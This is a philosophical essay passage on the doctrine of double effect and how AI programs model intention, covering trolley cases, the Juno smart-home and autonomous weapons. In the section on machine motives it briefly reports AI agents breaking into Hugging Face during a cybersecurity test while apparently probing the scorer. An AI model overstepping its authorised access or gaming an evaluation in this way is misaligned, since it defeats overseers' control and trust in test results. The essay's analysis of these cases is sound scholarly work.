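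### A right against being used

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to say what the pilot owes the children. He recasts double effect as a distinction between direct and indirect agency. By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harmful agency is direct when people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. It is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement, or when the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because his plan, unlike the tactical bomber's, makes use of the children.

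This definition helps with the problem of closeness. Bennett's terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead, so he can deny that he intends them to die. But he still intends to involve them, knowing that this will kill them, and that is enough to meet Quinn's definition.

Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because, besides the harm, it involves a "morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". In Kamm's summary, someone who kills people as a side effect may fail to treat their interests as a serious enough limit on what he does. Someone who uses them fails in this way too, and also treats them as there for his profit. This extra wrong does not make justification impossible. On Kamm's reading, Quinn's view could permit an army to terror-bomb a few hundred people instead of doing something that would kill a million others as a side effect.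 *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) also builds a secular version of the doctrine on Quinn's distinction, but offers a new rationale for it.

Thomson's example of the man crushed in the alcove gave some reason to doubt that using people is worse than disregarding them. *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz 1998) raises another problem. Quinn traces the wrong to the agent's objectionable reasons, which implies that any act done for such reasons is wrong. But people can have the same reasons for doing some of the acts that double effect is meant to permit. Suppose a tactical bomber attacks a munitions plant for its military value and assumes that the lives of the people nearby are his country's to sacrifice. If that presumption makes terror bombing wrong, it seems to make his raid wrong too. Quinn might answer that using people is presumptuous whatever the agent thinks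 of them. But then it is unclear what the presumption adds to the fact that the agent uses them.

Tadros gives a related explanation, that harming a woman as a means resembles coercing her because it makes her serve an end she could legitimately refuse to serve. Markoč replies that a woman who is about to die as a side effect could refuse for the same reason. Tadros says her case is different because she does not contribute to the goal, but Markoč thinks this only repeats that her death is not a means. Tadros's explanation also does not cover people who kill from hatred, since their victims serve no further end.

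Consent is another difficulty for explanations based on the victim. The dying patient asked the vengeful doctor for the injection, so it is hard to say that she treats him as available without his permission. If her intention makes the injection wrong, the injection still does not seem to wrong him. Moschella can still condemn the doctor, because the natural law prohibition on intending such harm holds even with consent. But in the natural law tradition, absolute rights only restate absolute prohibitions from the standpoint of the person protected, so they cannot explain why the prohibitions should concern intention.

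### What the victims can complain of

Kamm denies that people's rights depend on a pilot's reasons. She discusses a case, suggested by Thomson, of a bombardier who agrees to attack a munitions plant only because children will die in the raid. Kamm argues that if the value of destroying the plant justifies the deaths, his wanting the deaths cannot make them unjustified, and his side need not wait for someone with better motives. She also says that Baby Killer Nation, an imaginary country that pursues just causes only when doing so will kill children, does nothing impermissible by pursuing those causes.

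Kamm also thinks that people can act for a reason other than the one that justifies their act without acting badly. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant a parking space at some cost to himself, although he doesn't have to. She is about to decline when she learns that, if she accepts, other landlords will start giving their own tenants spaces. She accepts for that reason. Her landlord did not have to bear any cost for other landlords' tenants, but she has not treated him badly. Similarly, a woman might be entitled to kill an attacking conscript in self-defense but prefer to die. Kamm thinks that if his death would also terrorize the enemy into surrendering, she may kill him just to end the war, as long as killing him would still save her life. But unlike the conscript, the children in the hospital are not attacking anyone.

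In a passage that McMahan quotes, Kamm says that the terror bomber's victims "can point to no grounds affecting them" as reasons against his act. They will die in the same explosion whatever he hopes to achieve. She concludes that his bad intention alone does not give them a right that he refrain.

### The Altruistic Killer

McMahan uses a case he calls the Altruistic Killer to argue that this test would also undermine the difference between killing people and letting them die, a difference that both Kamm and Thomson accept in many cases.

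An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save the man by shooting the enemy, but your gun's recoil would break several of your bones, so you are not required to save him. You would normally do it anyway, out of generosity, but you know that his organs could save several other people, so you decide to let the enemy kill him. Anyone who thinks intention is irrelevant should accept that you may still stand aside. Then you realize that the enemy might damage the organs. To protect them, you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself, and the recoil breaks your bones.

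The man would have died at the same time anyway, so he seems unable to cite anything affecting him as a reason you should not have shot him. Yet shooting him seems impermissible. McMahan infers that the man's right not to be killed is stronger than his right to be saved, even though he has no reason to prefer that you let him be killed. If that is possible, the right against being killed as a means may also be stronger than the right against being killed as a side effect, as Quinn suggested.

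McMahan considers the objection that saving the man would break your bones, whereas not shooting him would require no sacrifice. He replies that people still find killing impermissible when not killing requires a sacrifice, and that in this case the killing breaks your bones. Another objection appeals to Bernard Williams's story of a traveler who meets a soldier about to execute twenty villagers. The soldier will free nineteen if the traveler kills one. Most people think the traveler may do so, but only because that villager would have died anyway. McMahan points out that you could have saved the man you shot, though he does not say when this kind of justification applies.

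Kamm might not agree that the killing is wrong. She discusses the trains that carried people to Nazi extermination camps, which the Allies were asked to bomb. She believes that if the passengers were certain to die soon, it would have been permissible to kill them as a means of saving others or ending the war. The man in McMahan's case is in a similar position, except that you could save him. If Kamm thought it permissible to kill him too, she would be rejecting the premise McMahan's argument starts from. But she says only that it is *sometimes* permissible to kill people who will be no worse off, and she could reasonably make an exception for those the killer could save.

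Alternatively, she could agree that the killing is wrong because it lacks a justification. McMahan takes her to believe that the benefit to people who need organs does not justify killing the man. But the value of the military facility does justify the children's deaths. So the man can complain about what you do to him, while the children can complain only about why the pilot does it. This does distinguish the cases, but the man can make his complaint without being any worse off, so "grounds affecting" a victim must include being killed without justification. Quinn can then ask why they should not also include being used.

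So McMahan shows that Kamm cannot dismiss Quinn's right merely because the victims are no worse off, but not that they have such a right. His argument is an analogy, and he says only that critics take a risk when they reject one of these distinctions while relying heavily on the other.

### Must others prevent it?

If a bad aim can make an act impermissible, it should presumably matter to people other than the agent. In her article on physician-assisted suicide, Thomson argues that anyone who loves the dying patient will want even a vengeful doctor to give him the drug. But if the doctor may not give it, "morality calls for us to feel ashamed of ourselves" for wanting her to. This wish does not seem shameful, which suggests that the doctor may give the drug.

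Markoč turns this challenge into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that intention affects permissibility. They can say that others should prevent acts done with bad intentions, or at least not encourage them. Or they can say that it is sometimes permissible to encourage an impermissible act.

Tadros thinks that others should sometimes prevent a person from acting on a bad intention. Suppose a bystander is about to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one man, but only because he hates that man. You could push the bystander aside and turn the trolley yourself to save the five. Tadros says you should let him turn it if he is more skilled, because saving people matters more than saving them respectfully. But if you and he differ only in your aims, Tadros thinks you are required to take his place, because the man has a right not to be killed with a disrespectful intention.

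Markoč compares this wrong with others. Suppose the bystander bears no ill will but is clumsy, so that his trolley will cut off the man's toe and leave him in intense pain for half a minute before killing him. You would have sufficient reason to take over, because you would spare the man that pain. Now suppose instead that the bystander can make himself intangible, and reached the switch by passing through the man's land without permission, leaving no trace. He has violated the man's property rights, but it is hard to believe that you should push him aside for that. Markoč sees no great difference in seriousness between this trespass and a hateful aim. Tadros would presumably disagree, and the comparison does not prove him wrong, though it does show how minor a wrong can seem when it changes nothing else.

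People often have good reason to change other people's intentions. Markoč expects many people to think we should put a drug in the water supply if it would remove a population's racist intentions. He explains that view by the harm such intentions usually cause. But the hateful bystander causes no more harm than a kind one would.

Markoč also reports a compromise from FitzPatrick. The hateful bystander may turn the trolley if he is alone, but he must step aside for someone with a better motive, although nobody may force him to. Markoč calls this unstable, because if the man's aim matters so little when he is alone, another person's arrival should not make it matter more. But a weak reason can be decisive when nothing opposes it. When he is alone, the five will die unless he acts, but once the other person is there, they will live whether he acts or not, so nobody is worse off if he steps aside.

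### Encouraging what the agent may not do

McMahan accepts the other side of the dilemma. He changes Alfred's story so that the cure is too rare and expensive for Alfred to be morally required to give it to his wife. Alfred still thinks it is poison and plans to give it to her. McMahan says we should encourage him to do so, even though he would believe he was murdering her and would be acting impermissibly. Thomson thinks a morality that makes us ashamed of wanting him to do this is too centered on the agent. McMahan replies that it is not agent-centered enough, because morality requires each of us not to act on wrongful intentions but does not similarly require us to stop others from doing so.

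In another of McMahan's cases, a commander correctly judges that destroying a military facility would help a just war enough to justify destroying the children's hospital beside it. He has two pilots. One would fly the mission for the right reason but is incompetent. The enemy would probably shoot him down, and if he got through, he would probably miss. The other is almost certain to hit the target, but he would fly only to destroy the hospital and cause terror. McMahan holds that the commander may send the competent pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly.

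McMahan recognizes some reasons not to send the competent pilot. The pilot will stain his moral record, which is bad for him. It may be worse for the children to die wrongfully than as a side effect of a justified attack, and an act done with a bad intention may itself be a worse event. But the success of the mission outweighs these reasons. To show how little they weigh, McMahan imagines a choice between preventing 100 people from being maliciously pushed off a cliff and preventing 101 others from accidentally stumbling off it. If the murderer would do no further harm, McMahan would prevent the accidents. He would do the same even if the accidents would cause only 100 deaths and one broken leg.

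The commander's choice is easy because the pilots differ so much in skill. Kamm would presumably send the competent pilot too, but would say he acts permissibly. If the two were equally skilled, McMahan's reasons would favor the pilot with the better motive. That seems right, although a real commander would also worry about what a man who wants to kill children might do on his next mission. The commander can also avoid ordering anything impermissible by ordering the pilot to bomb the facility, which the pilot could do for its military value. It is harder to say this about encouraging Alfred, who has no acceptable reason for giving his wife something he thinks is poison.

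Markoč objects that such examples beg the question, since a critic will say that Alfred and the terror bomber act permissibly. He prefers a case from Tadros that does not depend on anyone's intention. A child is drowning, and only an experienced sailor can handle the nearby boat. The sailor won't dive in because it would ruin his new suit, but he would use a claw hammer to pull the child out by the eye socket if you handed him one. It would be impermissible for him to do this, because he could save the child unharmed if he were willing to ruin his suit. But you may give him the hammer, because otherwise the child will drown. It can therefore be right to encourage an impermissible act, so Thomson's challenge fails. Markoč accepts this although he agrees with her about intention. He adds that if you could handle the boat yourself, you would have to save the child and keep the sailor from using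 the hammer. He does not think a bad aim alone would ever require you to intervene like this.

### A prohibition for the agent alone

On McMahan's view, the terror bomber must not act on his intention, but others have little reason to stop him apart from the harm he will cause. Other prohibitions work similarly. People who think it wrong to kill one person to save two can also think that a passer-by should prevent two fatal accidents rather than one murder. They treat the prohibition as addressed mainly to the would-be killer.

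But a prohibition on killing also protects people. Potential victims have good reason to want others to obey it, and may ask for help if someone disobeys it. The children beside the facility would gain nothing if the pilot obeyed a prohibition on aiming at them, since they would die anyway. A prohibition that only the pilot has reason to enforce would be something like a private vow. It would give him a reason to change his plan, and perhaps something to regret if he did not, but other people could ignore it.

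Markoč doubts that the reason not to aim at harm could concern only the agent. If aiming at harm is especially objectionable, he thinks, other people should at least have reason to hope that it happens less often. McMahan can agree, since he gives several reasons to wish that the competent pilot had a better intention. But on McMahan's own account, whatever is bad about a hundred murders apart from the deaths matters less to a third party than one broken leg.

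This is hard to reconcile with Quinn's explanation, which McMahan uses against Kamm. If the children's right against being used is strong enough to forbid an otherwise justified raid, one would expect others to have a substantial reason to protect it. Walen holds that a victim has a stronger right against the person with the bad intention than against someone who encourages that person. That may be true, but he would have to explain why it is so much stronger. Wedgwood's explanation fits the commander's choice better, because it concerns the agent's own involvement in the harm. But it leaves the pilot with a reason that matters to hardly anyone but him, and it is hard to see why such a reason should determine what he may do to other people.

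## How programs apply double effect when they choose

Anyone who writes double effect into a program has to specify exactly what the program should check when it checks an intention. Several research groups have tried, mostly with trolley problems described to the program in a few dozen statements. Their systems use an older style of AI, in which the program reasons from facts and rules that people write down. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed three that had applied double effect, compared with seven for utilitarianism.

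### Deriving an intention from a duty

One of the three is *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord. Their conditions are close to Mangan's four, except that the net benefit must exceed a fixed threshold. They add that if there are bad effects, the agent must prefer a situation in which it did not have to act. To check this, the program would have to work out what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which they left for future work.

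They wrote the other conditions in a logic with special operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ should be true. Simpler logics allow false inferences about such attitudes. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. In a simpler logic, it follows that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if she doesn't know whose knife it is.

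The program starts with a list of statements about the situation and tries to prove further statements from them. An action passes the condition on intention if the program can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect and cannot prove that the agent intends a bad one. So the action of an agent with a terrible aim will pass if the agent also has a good aim and the list leaves out the terrible one.

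To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If it can then no longer prove the second, the first was a means. For example, if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone, the program can't prove that the window breaks without the statements about the stone, so throwing the stone was the means. The test is cruder when the two effects involve the same object. If someone hits the window with a bat, the program deletes the statements about the window as well as those about the bat, so it can't prove that the window breaks, whether or not the hit was the means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect but good enough for a first attempt.

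In versions of Switch and Footbridge with two people in danger instead of five, the program approved the switch and rejected the push in a few seconds of computing time. Each death had a utility (a number for how good or bad something is) of −1, and the threshold for net benefit was 0.5.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derived the agent's intention from a duty. They included a statement that the agent ought to save the two people, because experimenters usually tell human participants that this is the goal. Under a rule in their logic, an agent intends to fulfill a duty if it has that duty in a situation, believes it has the duty, and knows it is in that situation. In both cases, the program proved that the agent intended to save the two and could not prove that it intended anyone's death, so both actions passed the condition on intention. The push failed only the condition on means, because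 the trolley would not stop without the third person's body.

A program that checked only causal order would have given the same two answers. The looking-inward objection does not apply to these simulations, because the program found the agent's "intention" by looking up what the agent ought to do.

It does apply to another of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, in which two self-driving cars can take the same actions and have the same utilities. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each car has to hit either a dog or a person. They say that the other car complies with double effect if it hits the dog, but the car that likes killing dogs does not. They conclude that nobody can check a system for compliance without access to its intentions. But the car that likes killing dogs presumably may not hit the person either, since that would do more harm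 than good. The person is then in the same position as Thomson's dying patient with the vengeful doctor.

Some programs, such as classical planners, have an intention that is easy to find. A classical planner searches for a series of actions leading to a goal someone has given it, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can treat that goal as what it intends. They would count one effect as a means to another if an earlier step in the plan requires the first effect and a later step produces the second. This rule is based on the content of the plan, not on motives, but it is too broad because the later step may not depend on the earlier one.

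A program can also apply the same conditions to someone else's intentions. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes software that would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. In one simulation it locks an attacker's gun, and in another it lets police officers shoot the attacker because double effect permits this. Such software would have to find out what the person holding the gun intends, which is difficult but does not require introspection.

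### The smart home that would not evacuate

In a second group of systems, the designer tells the program what each action is for. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes one, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library meant for machines such as companion robots. The designer models the situation, including the available actions and their consequences, and HERA checks each action against a chosen moral principle. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes related work by Felix Lindner and colleagues that checks whole plans and can give the reason a plan fails, for example that it involves lying and lying is bad.

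Juno is a new version of HERA that Louise Dennis helped to build. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains how Juno applies double effect. The designer gives each action and consequence a utility, writes rules about what causes what, and supplies an *intention relation*, a table linking each action to its intended consequences. For instance, the table might link turning on the lights to people being able to see.

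Juno permits an action if it meets these conditions:

1. The action does not have a negative utility of its own.
2. The table links it to no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The table links it to at least one consequence with a positive utility.
4. Nothing with a negative utility causes anything with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Juno counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first.

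Dennis and her colleagues used Juno for a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They considered a fire at night. If the lights are on, people can see, and if they can see and the house tells them to leave, they leave and are safe. Safety had a utility of 10, and having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. The designers expected the program to turn on the lights and start the evacuation, for a total utility of 9.

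The program ruled this out. Having the lights on was slightly bad, and nobody could have reached safety without them, so a bad effect was causing a good one. In daylight people could have seen their way out with the lights off, and the problem would not have arisen. Dennis and Fisher say that the designers had not fully grasped the fourth condition. Their printed model is simplified, and it seems to break the second and third conditions too, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence but does not list anyone's safety.

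The rule went wrong partly because it treats any drawback as a harm. Nobody who accepts double effect thinks it wrong to use electricity as a means of saving lives, and the doctrine even allows a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient. A better rule would apply the fourth condition only to serious harms, but someone would then have to tell the program which harms are serious.

Dennis and Fisher report that the designers could not agree on a solution but are beginning to favour a different one, which would record the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of zero, and the use of electricity would not cause anything good. The total would still be 9, and the evacuation could go ahead.

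This is the problem of closeness again. Only the description of the house, the fire and the electricity bill has changed. The same change would excuse someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. A designer could give the collision between the man's body and the trolley a utility of zero and record his death as a further consequence. His death would then cause nothing good, so the push would pass the fourth condition.

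Even if the people affected by a system approve the values and rules in its model, Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing specific requirements, such as that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night. Some researchers think this approval makes further checking unnecessary, but most people would have approved this model without noticing the flaw.

Juno looks up an action's intended consequences in a table that the designer filled in beforehand, and these need not have anything to do with why the program selects the action. A designer could list victory as the only intended consequence of bombing a hospital, and the raid would pass the second and third conditions. The fourth condition would have to rule it out, so in practice the program relies on causal order, as objective double effect does. The table also assigns intentions to kinds of action. McMahan's two pilots perform the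 same kind of action, so they would get the same intentions unless the designer listed "bombing to cause terror" as a separate action.

### Calculating what an agent intends

A program can also calculate an agent's intention from a model of what the agent believes and values. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use much the same test as the model of Hank at the trolley switch. They ask whether the agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. They assume that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so they can calculate what the agent would have done.

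Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a. Let U(b, S) be the expected utility of doing b instead, but with the outcomes in a set S fixed as they would have been under a. By doing a, the agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to some set S such that:

1. U(a) ≤ U(b, S) for at least one alternative b.
2. No smaller set taken from S meets condition 1.

The first condition means that once the outcomes in S are guaranteed, the agent has no further reason to prefer a to b. The definition uses sets because people sometimes need several reasons to act. A woman may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but be unwilling to give for any one of these reasons alone. The second condition excludes irrelevant outcomes, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

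Suppose two pilots can each bomb McMahan's military facility or stay at base. Both give the enemy's surrender a utility of 10, the children's deaths −4 and the flight itself −1. Both expect the raid to destroy the facility, kill the children and end the war, so flying is worth 5 and staying at base 0. They disagree only about why the enemy will surrender. The tactical pilot thinks the loss of the facility will cause the surrender, while the terror pilot thinks the children's deaths will. A third pilot thinks either would be enough.

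The table shows what staying at base would be worth to each pilot if one result of the raid were guaranteed to happen anyway. If the figure is 5 or more, the pilot does not need to fly, so the pilot intends that result.

| Guaranteed result | Tactical pilot | Terror pilot | Third pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facility is destroyed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The children die | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| The enemy surrenders | 10 | 10 | 10 |

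If the children were going to die anyway, the tactical pilot would still need to fly, because he believes the war would otherwise go on. The terror pilot could stay at base, since the deaths would bring about the surrender (10 − 4 = 6). So the terror pilot intends the deaths and the tactical pilot does not. A program applying double effect could use this result to approve the tactical pilot's raid and reject the terror pilot's.

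The calculation depends on what each pilot believes about the enemy, not on malice, since both dislike the deaths equally. It also does not require a pilot to have formed an intention already. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe intending an outcome as prospective, so an agent can work out in advance what it would intend by each option. Thomson's complaint about looking inward is therefore weak here. It would be stronger if the pilots differed in their values, for example if one of them gave the children's deaths a positive utility. The program would then be using a motive, although a program that ranks its options by utility has to use the same numbers anyway.

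The third pilot shows that the definition leaves out an agent's commitment to one way of reaching a goal. McMahan's tactical and terror bombers can have exactly the same beliefs, including the belief that either result of the raid would end the war. If they also have the same values, the definition gives them the same intentions, and both count as intending the deaths. This fairly describes an agent that only maximizes utility. If the facility turned out to be a decoy, such an agent would bomb the hospital anyway, because the deaths alone would make the flight worth 5. But McMahan's tactical bomber is committed to one way of winning. To represent him, a designer would have to add something like Bratman's plans or change his values.

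Under this definition, an agent also cannot follow the advice that defenders of double effect usually give, which is to drop the bombs but not in order to kill the children. In this model, an agent's beliefs and values determine what it intends by each action, so it cannot drop the same bombs with a better intention and can only choose a different action. A program that combined this definition with double effect would have to refuse the raid, as an agent would on Hurka's strict reading of the doctrine.

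The result also depends on how whoever builds the model divides up the outcomes. If the model of Loop separates the trolley hitting the man from his death, the bystander intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend his death, as in the model of Hank's choice. If the model treats them as one event, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that treating them as one event is suitable if the bystander cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

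The other choice is which alternatives to compare. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim, save George or do nothing. He values each life saved at 10, the trouble of either rescue at −1 and the loss of his new shoes at −10.5. Only saving Tom and Jim would ruin the shoes, so he saves George, for a total of 9 instead of 8.5. If we compare this only with doing nothing, his only intention is to save George, but if we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well.

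### Testing for intentions from outside

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention and corrects a fault in it. The paper's example is an algorithm that recommends videos to keep someone watching. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app on, which counts as watching but is outside the algorithm's control. Because this is the best result the algorithm could get, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the viewer to watch when he falls asleep but not when its recommendations keep him awake. The paper proposes a definition under which an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

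Their definition separates intended effects from foreseen side effects, as double effect requires. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The law sometimes treats an almost certain side effect as intended, for instance when someone blows up a plane for the insurance and kills the passengers. A program that used this broader legal notion could not apply double effect, because it would count the tactical bomber as intending the deaths.

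Ward and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing an agent's beliefs or values. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent's behavior changes. A change is evidence that the agent intended the outcome. They apply this test to a program that had learned to play a video game in which the player runs to the end of a level to collect a coin. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still went on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behavior.

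They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple".

Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but declined when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the new wording may have led GPT-4 to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The test works only if the observer can guarantee an outcome without changing anything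 else that matters, which is difficult when the observer can do so only by adding a sentence to a conversation.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition of intention in AI an open problem, and notes that a leading textbook described the search for one as "the road to hell". Some newer proposals would not suit double effect. In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), an agent plans whatever its strategy is bound to bring about. Taken on its own, this would mean that the tactical bomber plans the children's deaths, since his strategy makes them certain.

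*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention to programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, without planning ahead. Under this definition, a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't require a plan, so such a program might have intentions, although the paper concedes that calling its learned tendencies "beliefs" may be a stretch. Any intentions it does have couldn't be found by examining its plan, because it doesn't make one.

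*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition by Ward and colleagues to decide what counts as deception, but applies it to how people design a system. It treats an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Under this approach, finding out whether a system intends to deceive requires asking what its designers built it to do, and the system does not have to examine itself.

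## Whether a machine needs to know its own motives

Suppose an army uses a program to decide which targets its drones attack. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the program needs principles about acts and circumstances but no information about its own motives. It could apply Scanlon's rule for the use of force in war by estimating what each attack would achieve and how many civilians it would kill.

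The people who assess the program would still be interested in its motives, or whatever a machine has in place of motives. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. It reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. That finding helps diagnose what went wrong, but the break-in was unauthorized whatever the motive.

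If defenders of double effect are right, the army's program must also reject plans that use harm as a means, but it can identify these by examining each plan's steps. It would need to know its own motives only on a stricter view, such as Hanser's, which makes permissibility depend on the agent's actual reasons for acting.

### Machines and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, go further and argue that having the wrong kind of mind can disqualify a machine from making such decisions at all. They are concerned with weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without a human operator. One of their two objections is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for a computer to follow. The other is supposed to hold even if the weapon's decisions are as good as a human's:

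1. Whoever or whatever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons, so it cannot act for the right ones.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

Purves and his co-authors allow that something else could outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. To support premise 2, they rely on accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. On one of these, Scanlon's, taking something as a reason is much like having a belief, and they think a machine cannot have an attitude of that kind.

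Premise 1 extends a traditional requirement of just war theory, that a state's leaders go to war with the right intention. Purves and colleagues apply this requirement to every soldier's decisions during the fighting. They support the premise with a story that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, but he attacks only legitimate targets and never uses disproportionate force. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending a machine.

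Thomson and Scanlon would reject premise 1. On Scanlon's account, each of the sociopath's attacks is permissible because of what he attacks and how much force he uses. His indifference affects what the killings mean, and other people may have good reason to avoid him after the war. Purves and colleagues also describe a man who gives Mary flowers. He acts generously if he wants to cheer her up and spitefully if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Scanlon could accept this description and add that giving Mary the flowers is permissible in either case.

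Many defenders of double effect should reject premise 1 too. As McMahan pointed out in reply to Scanlon, their doctrine does not require people to act for the best reason. The sociopath follows the rules of war for a poor reason, but he does not aim at any civilian's death. A weapon cannot act for wrongful reasons if it cannot act for reasons at all.

The story may still make people uneasy, but perhaps only because a man like this would just as readily obey an order to massacre civilians. Purves and colleagues stipulate that he follows the rules, but it is hard to read about him without thinking of what such people might do. A similar worry about a weapon would concern its reliability, and testing could reduce that worry. Purves and colleagues want an objection that would remain however well the weapon performed.

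They could reply that they are judging the people who deploy the weapon, not the weapon's own acts. Perhaps a state owes it to enemy soldiers to let only someone who takes their deaths seriously decide whether to kill them. But this raises Kamm's question about the children near the munitions plant again. The soldiers would die in the same attack whoever chose the target, so defenders of this reply have to explain why the soldiers are owed this as well.

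Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention, since the chain of command makes them responsible for what their soldiers do. On this view, a weapon without intentions is no worse than an obedient soldier. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that if a weapon's behavior directly expressed its commanders' reasons for deploying it, that would not favor sending human troops instead, even ideal ones. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) also concludes that the argument of Purves and colleagues is unsound.

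Purves and colleagues' argument may also rule out self-driving cars, which might have to choose which of two people to hit. They answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and would seldom make lethal decisions, but they accept that perhaps no autonomous system should make such decisions. Dombrovszki objects that combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, so a fair comparison with cars should count only the civilians a weapon kills by accident. This objection misses part of the argument, because premise 1 covers every decision to kill, including decisions to kill combatants. But for the same reason, it is hard to see why cars should be exempt just because their lethal decisions are rare.

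If machines have no intentions, double effect has a gap, because its condition against intending harm will never rule out anything a machine does. A commander who sends drones to terrorize a city intends the harm himself, but a commander who tells a program to end the war and lets it choose the targets may not intend the harm that results.

### Objective standards

A similar gap exists in law, where liability often depends on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so people might escape liability by using a program to do what they would otherwise have done themselves. They propose two remedies already familiar in law. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can ignore intention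 and ask whether the conduct met an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done.

The people and companies that design, train and use an AI program are responsible for it, and they should not owe less care because they have replaced a human with a machine. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a public figure's crimes, and it invents some. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. But if a person writes a prompt in order to produce defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, Ayres and Balkin would count that intention against the person.

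In their explanation, the law considers a speaker's state of mind only because a subjective standard protects people's freedom to speak. If people could lose a lawsuit over an innocent mistake, they might be afraid to say things that are true and important. This explanation does not rely on double effect. A program has no freedom of speech to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it.

Presuming that a program intends whatever it can foresee would remove the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, on which double effect depends. The objective standard is closer to Scanlon's rule, which depends on what someone should have expected an act to achieve. Yet it need not favor the critics, because a reasonable person might refuse to kill people as a means, and a court could require the same of a drone's makers without ascribing any intention to the drone. But the court could not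 use this standard to distinguish between McMahan's two pilots, who do the same thing with the same expected results.

Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to speak of intention. *The Phantom Agent* proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed strategies. Such persistence is part of what Bratman means by intending a result, and an observer can look for it without asking the system about its motives.

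### What language models report about their reasons

Whether a system could inspect its motives is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in large language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the results.

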